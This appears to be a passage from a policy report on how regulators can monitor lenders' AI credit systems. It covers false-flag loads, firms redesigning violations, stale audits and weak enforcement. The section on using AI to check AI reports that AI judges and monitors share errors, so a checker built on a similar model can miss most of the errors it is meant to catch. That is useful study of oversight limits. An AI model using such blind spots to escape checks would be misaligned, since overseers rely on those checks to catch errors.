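Even if software checks every decision, limits may still be needed because many of its flags can be false. Suppose the invented regulator runs a monitoring tool on all ten million decisions, of which 1% are unlawful. The tool catches 90% of the unlawful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. It flags 90,000 of the 100,000 unlawful decisions and 99,000 of the 9.9 million lawful ones, so 52% of its 189,000 flags are false.

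Reviewing the flags would take 472 staff at half a day per flag. Even at ten minutes per flag, it would take about 20, more than twice the 8.2 staff who carry out the audits. The number of flags also grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

| Unlawful decisions | Share the tool catches | False positive rate | Flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 189,000 | 52% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% | 198,000 | 50% |
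| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 99,900 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 108,900 | 92% |

Improving detection from 90% to 99% adds 9,000 flags, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% removes 89,100. The last row shows that when lenders break the law less often, reviewers waste more of their time, because almost all of the remaining flags are false.

An error rate that seems strict may therefore be too loose for a large market. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose that some AI laws take effect only once software can check compliance cheaply and accurately. Their illustrative limits, for a test of whether an AI model could help somebody engineer a pathogen, are 1% for false positives, 1% for false negatives and $10,000 per evaluation. A 1% false positive rate would seldom cause a false alarm with only a few dozen models a year. The same limits would allow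 the 198,000 flags in the second row if applied to the ten million credit decisions.

Whether so many flags are a problem depends on the regulator's goal. If it has promised to correct each unlawful decision, it has to review every flagged file. If it wants to deter lenders from breaking the law, it can use the flags to choose which files to open. At a lender that breaks the law in 1% of its decisions, 48% of flagged files contain a violation. Reading two flagged files gives the same 60% chance of finding a violation as reading 115 files at random, so the 14 audits take 4.3 staff instead of 8.2.

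The number of flags can alert the regulator to a problem before it opens any file. With 200,000 decisions a year, a lawful lender would produce about 2,000 flags and a lender with the 1% violation about 3,780, a difference far too large to be due to chance. However, a lender with unusual customers may attract more false flags, so a high count justifies an audit but doesn't prove a violation.

Companies that monitor their own AI agents have the same difficulty. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients. Storing every step the agents take becomes impractical, and someone with the right expertise has to judge whether a flagged decision was defensible or discriminatory. In cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, they routinely miss critical ones and 71% report burnout.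 So besides taking up reviewers' time, false flags make them less likely to notice the true ones.

Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring high-risk uses most heavily and checking in two stages. Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for the classifiers that screen its models' outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more intensive one only on what looks risky. The invented regulator could likewise pass its 189,000 flags to a second tool. If that tool were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would keep 81,000 of the true flags and only 990 of the false ones. The second tool could not recover the 10,000 violations that the first one missed.

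### Firms that redesign the violation

All of this assumes that lenders don't change their behaviour as monitoring improves. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a firm that does. The regulator commits to a detection technology, and the firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator detects and punishes the conduct, the firm can stop, or pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it afresh. When the law limits the punishment, the model has three possible equilibria: the firm complies from the start, causes harm until the regulator recognises it, or redesigns the violation repeatedly.

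A regulator can spend more and achieve nothing, as an invented example shows. Suppose a violation earns each of the 50 lenders €2 million a year, which the lender keeps even when caught. The regulator can fine a lender at most €300,000 for each version of the violation, and designing a new version costs the lender €200,000. A new version is therefore profitable if it earns more than €500,000 before the regulator recognises it. Earning that much takes three months. The original violation has no redesign cost, so it becomes profitable after 1.8 months.

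| Months the regulator needs to recognise a version | Lender's response | Cases from 50 lenders |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Redesigns every time | 50 a year |
| 6 | Redesigns every time | 100 a year |
| 4 | Redesigns every time | 150 a year |
| 2.5 | Stops after the first case | 50 in total |
| 1.5 | Never starts | None |

A regulator that speeds up from 12 months to four triples its cases, and at 120 person-days per investigation it needs 90 staff instead of 30. Customers are no better off, because every lender still breaks the law all year. Speeding up further, to 2.5 months, ends the redesigns. Jin and colleagues call the first result congestion and conclude that investment in AI monitoring reduces harm only once that investment crosses a threshold.

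The threshold rises if firms use AI too. If AI cut the cost of a redesign from €200,000 to €50,000, a new version would pay for itself after 2.1 months. A regulator that needed 2.5 months would no longer stop the lenders and would face 240 cases a year.

*Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a companion article for lawyers, distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising a new pattern of conduct, and argues that an agency's success depends on how fast it learns new patterns. It extends this argument from competition law to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where the conduct is clearly illegal and offenders constantly vary it.

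How easily a lender can get around a rule by redesigning its system depends on the rule. A lender barred from using ethnicity can replace it with postcodes, then with shopping habits, then with the type of phone an applicant owns. A rule against unjustified gaps in approval rates covers all of these at once, so switching from one to another would not help. Lenders have fewer ways around the duty to have a person check refusals, although a lender that had been skipping the checks could start doing them in ten seconds each.

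A regulator can also cross the threshold through stronger penalties rather than faster detection. In the invented example, a maximum fine of €1 million would make redesign unprofitable for the lender if the regulator recognised each version within seven months. Letting the regulator recover the lender's gain would work even better, because the lender would then lose money on every version the regulator eventually recognised. The model is theoretical and uses no data, so it cannot be used to locate a real agency's threshold. But a regulator that has bought a monitoring tool and sees its caseload rise should find out whether the new cases come from firms it has already punished. If they do, more of the same monitoring may only produce more cases.

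### Using AI to check AI

A tool that halves review time once has the same effect as doubling the staff, so at 30% annual growth the regulator could keep up for another 2.6 years. To keep up permanently, the time people spend on each item would have to fall by 23% every year. AI could manage this for a while if it took over one part of the work after another. O'Keefe and Frazier expect it to run safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for incidents and answer regulators' questions. They suggest less frequent inspections for firms that properly use an approved system of this kind. But some work needs a person, and better software can't shorten a six-month waiting period. Reports that take less work to produce may also be longer and more frequent, which gives the regulator more to read unless it automates the reading too.

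Few financial supervisors have done so. In May 2026 IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) describes its three parts: risks to consider, tools for examining areas such as governance and record-keeping, and indicators of how firms use AI. The toolkit covers systems from older statistical models to AI agents, but it is not binding. According to IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), most members that answered its survey did not use AI in their own monitoring. A few used it to find outliers or search filings, and only a few could monitor in real time.

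A separate IOSCO survey of 49 authorities, from early 2025, suggests that they want to do more. Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026) reports that 92% named efficiency as a reason for adopting supervisory technology and half had a budget for it. Only 4% saw staff redundancy as a barrier, and IOSCO presents the technology as a complement to supervisors' work. The most common worry was security, which 86% rated as a high or critical risk, and this is sensible for an agency that would collect the logs of every firm it supervises.

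A less visible risk is that the regulator's AI makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their errors. Ten judges built from five smaller open models had an average error correlation of 0.21. By the paper's formula, n judges with correlation ρ carry as much independent evidence as

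n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

judges, which comes to 3.5 for the ten.

Better models made fewer errors but shared more of them. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities grow, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found higher correlation among accurate models and among those from the same developer.

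Correlated errors can make a regulator's checks much less effective. Suppose a lender's system and the regulator's checker each get 8% of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, the checker misses 8% of the lender's errors, but if the correlation is 0.56, it misses 60% (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). The correlation may be much lower between a language model and a conventional credit model, which works on numbers. A high correlation is more likely where a lender uses a language model to write or review the reasons for refusals, because the regulator would probably check those reasons with a similar model.

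A checker bought from another company may still repeat the first system's errors. In the main test by Hossain and colleagues, leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as models from a single provider. Using a different kind of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster models built for making decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and passing cases from one kind to the other brought little improvement. These findings weaken the case for two-stage monitoring. If the invented regulator's second tool repeated half of the first tool's false positives, about 50,000 false flags would remain instead of 990.

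Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's evidence from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. On the main test, however, a majority vote of three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. The mixed panel did better on a second test, on safety, where the leading models were less accurate. A regulator would need cases with known answers to find out whether a mixed panel would be more accurate for its own decisions.

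Naito's more basic objection is that if a person has to answer for each approval, that person must also check the AI's check. This is convincing where the law demands human judgement on every item. It is weaker where the regulator needs only a reliable error rate, because people can estimate the tool's error rate from a sample that does not need to grow with the number of decisions. The invented regulator could draw its usual 1,610 files from decisions the tool did not flag. Reviewers would find about one violation if the tool missed 10% of them, as its supplier promised, and about eight if it missed 60%.

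Some checks avoid shared errors because they involve no judgement. A simple program can search all ten million logs for a reviewer's name and the time of the review, and a language model's blind spots do not affect it. The program cannot detect whether the reviewer read the file, but it could list every review that took less than a minute for auditors to investigate.

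## Testing whether the estimate can be trusted

The estimate that the invented regulator needs 14 audits a year depends on three guesses: a violation earns a lender €2 million, the fine is €10 million, and an audit finds an existing violation 60% of the time. If the gain is €4 million instead, the regulator needs 24 audits. Halving the fine would also mean 24 audits, because the number needed depends on the ratio of the gain to the fine.

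A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other plausible inputs. If the gain could be €1, €2 or €4 million, the fine €5, €10 or €20 million, and the detection probability 0.45, 0.6 or 0.75, there are 27 combinations to test.

| Audits a year | Combinations in which they deter lenders | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 11.8 |
| 24 | 22 | 14.1 |
| 32 | 25 | 18.8 |
| 50 | 27 | 29.4 |

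The combinations aren't equally likely, so 15 out of 27 is not a probability. But the table shows that 14 audits leave little room for error. When in doubt, the regulator should round up, because ten unnecessary audits cost about €1.1 million a year at the German price, while one too few can make violations profitable for all 50 lenders.

Even well-funded agencies get their inputs wrong. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has estimated the share of tax left unpaid every year since 2005–06. Its estimate for 2022–23 was 4.8% in the 2024 edition, 5.7% a year later and 6.6% in 2026. HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026) gives these figures and attributes the revisions to better data and methods. If the invented regulator had underestimated the gain from a violation by the same proportion, it would need 18 audits.

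### Data from places already inspected

Past audits can improve the inputs, but they cover only the lenders that the regulator chose to audit. Suppose the 50 lenders fall into two groups of 25, with five violators in each. If the regulator audits seven lenders per group, there is a 48% chance that it catches at least one violator in one group and none in the other. If it then moves all 14 audits to the group where it found violators, it will catch an average of 1.7 a year there. It will catch none in the other group because it no longer audits there, so its records will seem to confirm its choice even though both groups have the same number of violators.

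*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proves that when police patrols follow data on crimes that earlier patrols discovered, officers can keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Reports from the public weaken this feedback loop but don't remove it. *Predictive Enforcement* (2024), an earlier version of Che, Kim and Mierendorff's paper on data-driven monitoring, shows that patrols can be poorly allocated even when the predictions are unbiased. A short-sighted enforcer sends too many patrols to an area with a known high crime rate because it ignores what it could learn elsewhere.

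*Beyond Ads* (2021) suggests testing for such a loop by looking for a factory that pollutes more often than another but is inspected less. To do this, a regulator needs to know how often the neglected factory pollutes, which requires some inspections that don't follow the predictions. The IRS, the US tax authority, audits a random sample of taxpayers as well as those it selects by risk. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study using IRS audit data, found that even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias in estimates of non-compliance.

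Reserving a few audits for a neglected group works less well when there are only 14 in total. If the hypothetical regulator reserved four, it would have a 40% chance each year of catching any violator in that group. It should therefore add a quick check of all 50 lenders, such as a comparison of approval rates from their logs. Chicago's food inspectors avoid much of the problem because they visit every establishment eventually and use predictions only to decide which to visit first. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) also warns against judging a system by its hit rate. A rival system that tracked symptoms of food poisoning in Google users' searches had a better hit rate, but it led to only 132 inspections, compared with 9,495 routine ones over the same period.

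### One fault at every lender

If each of 14 audits has a 0.4 chance of missing a fault, and the audits fail independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.4^14, or about 3 in a million. Now suppose all 50 lenders rent the same credit model, and the auditors all use a test that cannot detect 40% of the faults such a model might have. If one audit misses the fault, so do the other 13, and the chance that all 14 miss it is 0.4. Even a 10% chance that the shared test cannot detect the fault means the regulator misses it at least 10% of the time, however many audits it does.

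Audits may still deter a lender that doesn't know what the auditors overlook, because it expects them to find a violation 60% of the time. Once the lender learns about the blind spot, d is zero for any violation it hides there. Unintended faults are a bigger worry, because they can harm customers of every lender before anyone notices.

Shared suppliers have already caused simultaneous failures. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, describe a ransomware attack on one technology provider that cut roughly 300 Indian banks off from the payments network. Different suppliers would have helped there, but capable AI models from different companies may still fail together, as AI judges do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found such joint failures among AI agents in financial markets but leaves open whether they occur in other fields.

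*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* simulates 20 employers, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that agreement is justified, since some applicants suit the job better than others. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that relying on one algorithm makes people more likely to be excluded from every opportunity, and they find none of the usual objections to monoculture decisive.

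With only one model to examine, the regulator has time to examine it more than once. Three examinations by different methods, each with an independent 0.4 chance of missing the fault, would all miss it only 6.4% of the time. At 60 person-days each, they would take less than one full-time post. The regulator could find out how much the lenders have in common by submitting the same few hundred test applications to all 50 and counting how many applicants every lender refuses.

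### Harm too large to average

Suppose the 50 lenders start using an AI agent that moves customers' money, and at each lender it has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a failure that costs €1 billion. The average cost is €1 million a year per lender, or €50 million for the whole market, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, there is about a 5% chance each year that at least one lender suffers a failure. If all the lenders use the same agent and it fails everywhere at once, there is a 0.1% chance each year of losing €50 billion. A €2 billion compensation fund would nearly always cover the losses from independent failures, but it could not cover a failure at every lender at once.

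Regulators can't show from experience that a failure shared by all lenders is rare enough. By the rule of three, they need 3,000 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that the annual chance is below one in 1,000. Fifty lenders that fail independently would accumulate that record in 60 years. If they all fail together, each year counts only once, so it would take 3,000 years. Fines don't solve the problem either, because no lender could pay for the damage.

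Juneja and Sane think regulators should normally judge results and leave the methods to the firm. This works only if the regulator can observe the results and trace them to a cause, and if someone can reverse the harm or compensate for it. They point out that engineers can often design a system to meet these conditions. For example, a cap on the agent's daily payments or a 24-hour delay on large transfers could keep a failure from ruining the lender.

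The regulator should approve the agent in advance only if its examiners can test whether these limits hold. If they can't, and the worst failure would cause more harm than anyone could compensate for, the regulator should refuse. Refusal denies customers the agent's benefits, but the regulator can reverse it when better tests become available.

### Violations that leave no trace

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to require such audits of commercial products. The city's consumer protection department received two complaints in two years, and its staff found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to *NYC Local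 Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

If the department's one finding was among those 17, its reviewers noticed at most 6% of the problems. If the invented regulator's sensitivity were 6% instead of 80%, its detection probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.07. The threshold audit rate would be about 2.5, so no number of yearly audits could deter lenders. The comparison is rough because checking published reports differs from reading loan files, and because a potential problem may not be a violation.

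The low number of complaints isn't reassuring either. The comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that job applicants often don't know AI is screening them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* says that companies largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, so a missing bias audit doesn't prove a violation.

Some harms leave no case file for an auditor to read. If a lender's advertising system doesn't show an offer to people in certain postcodes, they don't apply, and there is no refusal to review. The regulator would have to look outside the lender, for example by creating matched test profiles and comparing the offers they receive. For people who did apply, Juneja and Sane suggest using credit bureau data to see which refused applicants got a loan elsewhere and how they fared.

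A complete log may still lack the fact that matters. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) gives the example of a basic log that records an AI agent's action but not whether anyone had the authority and time to stop it. In the invented case, a reviewer's name on every refusal doesn't prove that the reviewer could have overturned them. The lender would also have to record the reviewer's powers and how long each case was open before the refusal went out. Janssen argues this from constructed examples and has not yet reported the planned experiment with expert panels.

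Governments can also reduce the information regulators receive. In May 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large American lenders, removed prices and reasons for denial from the data it will collect on small-business loans. The bureau says on its page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, that the changes eliminate unnecessary burdens that would raise the cost of credit. Without those data, it is harder to tell whether lenders refuse similar businesses for different reasons.

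### After the auditors leave

An audit describes the system as it was when it was audited. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes two ways a rented model can change afterwards. The provider may keep the model but alter its settings, safety filters or infrastructure, or it may substitute another model under the same name. The provider makes either change on its own, and nothing in the old audit result shows that the result is out of date. Similarly, *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that compliance documents may describe a different model from the one customers are using.

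Suppose each monthly update to a hypothetical lender's system has a 5% chance of changing something the auditors tested. The chance that the audit still describes the system is then 54% after a year. With 14 audits a year across 50 lenders, each lender is audited every 3.6 years on average, and by then the chance has fallen to 11%. Deterrence doesn't suffer much, because a lender that starts a new violation still risks an audit that year. But if the regulator has let a lender review fewer decisions because of a clean audit, the regulator may be relying on results that no longer apply to the lender's system.

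The regulator can detect many changes with little effort by having each lender's system score the same 200 test applications every month. If the scores move, something has changed, but the new behaviour may be lawful, so forbidding any change in the scores would be too strict. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) criticises an earlier method as too strict in this way, because a model that must keep its answers on the audited cases can hardly change at all. It looks instead for updates that preserve the property under audit. A regulator could similarly let scores move and recalculate the gap in approval rates.

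Repeating an old test can still miss discrimination that has moved to a later stage. *Auditing a Moving Target* recounts that after ride-sharing companies changed what drivers could see about a passenger's request, researchers no longer found discrimination in which requests drivers accepted, but did find it in which rides they later cancelled. Unequal treatment at a lender might similarly move from approvals to credit limits or waiting times, so some tests should cover the stages after approval.

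Conditions can change even if the model doesn't. Juneja and Sane propose that a bank keep a small share of accounts on its previous system after introducing a new one. If approvals for one group decline under both systems, the cause is probably a change in the applicants or the economy. If they decline only under the new system, the bank can trace the change to a version and reverse it.

### Lenders that make mistakes

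The deterrence condition assumes that lenders break rules for profit, but rules are also broken through carelessness and error. HMRC attributes 35% of Britain's unpaid tax to carelessness, 16% to error and only 12% to evasion. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) describes such breakdowns as illustrative, but carelessness and error together would still far exceed evasion even if the figures were fairly inaccurate.

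Fines can reduce carelessness by making care worth its cost, but they do little about a lender that misunderstands the rule or doesn't know its software breaks it. Suppose five of the 50 lenders skip the required human check by mistake. The 14 audits find each of them with probability 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 a year, so a lender could continue for about six years on average before an audit found the mistake. Auditing every lender once a year would reduce this to 1.7 years but would take 29 staff.

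Guidance is a much cheaper remedy. The regulator could give all 50 lenders a program that searches their logs for refusals without a reviewer's name, and let them correct any they find without a penalty if they report them within a month. In Tax Adviser's *Tax gap up*, the British tax professionals' body ATT also calls for better support, clearer guidance and simpler processes, because of the importance of error and carelessness.

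To tell mistakes from deliberate violations, auditors can check who benefited. Mistakes should sometimes cost the lender money, for example when its software skips checks and approves loans it should have refused. If nearly every fault saves the lender money, the regulator has good reason to suspect that the lender intended them, or at least chose not to look for them.

### Findings that lead nowhere

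Suppose the invented regulator penalises only a share q of the violations its auditors find. The deterrence condition becomes

a × d × q × (F + G) ≥ G.

If q is one half, the regulator needs 28 audits instead of 14. If q is a quarter, it would need 56, which is more than the number of lenders.

The CFPB had 1,623 employees in April 2025, far more than any AI regulator, but its acting directors had ordered staff to stop work that February. According to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the bureau's inspector general, the orders paused 274 examinations and 80 investigations. By January 2026 the bureau had resumed 14 of those examinations, opened two investigations and dismissed 18 lawsuits it had filed. It spent about $550 million in those 13 months. For part of February 2025, consumer complaints didn't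 reach the companies concerned, and the staff who might have noticed had been ordered to stop work.

The bureau's leaders described most of the lawsuits as overreach by the previous director, and the inspector general took no position on how much enforcement is right. The reason for dropping cases hardly matters to an estimate of monitoring capacity, because a lender that expects the regulator to drop its case has little to fear from even an excellent audit.

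The law can have the same effect on one kind of violation. Under CFPB rules in force since 21 July 2026, the federal law against credit discrimination does not cover lending policies merely because they have unequal effects. The bureau had already stopped using such effects in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). An examiner who finds a large gap in approval rates therefore needs evidence of intent before the bureau will treat it as a violation. Two groups of plaintiffs are challenging the rule. Written arguments in the first case continue until January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026). Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) describes the second case, which was filed in October.

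Industry capture is harder to see than a stop-work order because it may affect only a few firms. Suppose the invented regulator penalises 90% of the violations it finds at 47 lenders but only 20% at the three largest. The average across lenders is still 86%, even though no number of audits would deter the largest three. A regulator should therefore publish how many findings led to penalties, broken down by lender size. Fixed penalties for simple violations, such as a missing log, would also leave less room for industry pressure. For serious violations, the legislature could let another authority or the injured customers bring the case if the regulator doesn't.

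### Scores that look measured

A single score for monitoring capacity would depend on how its parts are weighted, and nobody has measured which weights are right. Suppose a score rates a regulator's staff, expertise and access to systems from 0 to 100, and an average above 60 means the regulator is ready to grant more discretion. A regulator with 80 for staff, 60 for expertise and 30 for access scores 57 with equal weights and fails. If staff count for 50%, expertise for 30% and access for 20%, the same regulator scores 64 and passes.

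An average also hides failures that strength elsewhere can't make up for. With equal weights, a regulator with perfect marks for staff and expertise but no access would score 67 and pass, even though its auditors couldn't read any files.

Published thresholds can have the same weakness even when their formulas are sound. In the cost model of Darapaneni and colleagues, the advice to review 67% of decisions when an unreviewed one does €5 of harm depends on β, which represents how errors spread and has not been measured. If β were half as large, the answer would be 33%, and if it were twice as large, 83%, so even the first digit of 67% is doubtful.

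Such models are useful for showing which inputs affect the estimate and in which direction. A regulator that quotes their results should say which inputs it has measured. It should also give the range of results that plausible inputs produce, as Stein and colleagues did for public auditors of advanced AI.

### A test for the regulator's own estimate

A regulator could run these checks before each budget request. Most need only records it already has and a few weeks of staff time.

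1. Double the gain, halve the fine and recalculate. The invented regulator would need 50 × 4 / (0.6 × 9) = 37.04 audits, or 38 in practice. If it could never afford that many, it should measure the gain and the likely fine more carefully before it grants more discretion.
2. Plant 20 known faults of several kinds in the reviewers' files. Reviewers who really notice 80% of faults would catch 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time, so a result that low means the estimate is too optimistic. If the missed faults are all of one kind, add a different method of testing instead of more files.
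3. Describe the worst failure that could hit all deployers at once, and name who would pay for it. If nobody could, leave that use of AI out of the audit plan and decide whether to approve it in advance or refuse it.
4. Resubmit test applications from the last audit of each deployer. Where the answers have changed, stop relying on that audit until someone has repeated the relevant tests.
5. Compare violations found in random audits with those found through complaints and risk scores. If the random audits turn up kinds of violation that the other sources never do, increase the random share.
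6. Take the last 20 confirmed violations and count how many led to a penalty and how many had earned the deployer money. If only ten led to a penalty, double the number of audits in the estimate or fix the enforcement process. If few were profitable, spend the next euro on guidance.

If the regulator can't complete a check because it lacks the records, it should count the check as failed.
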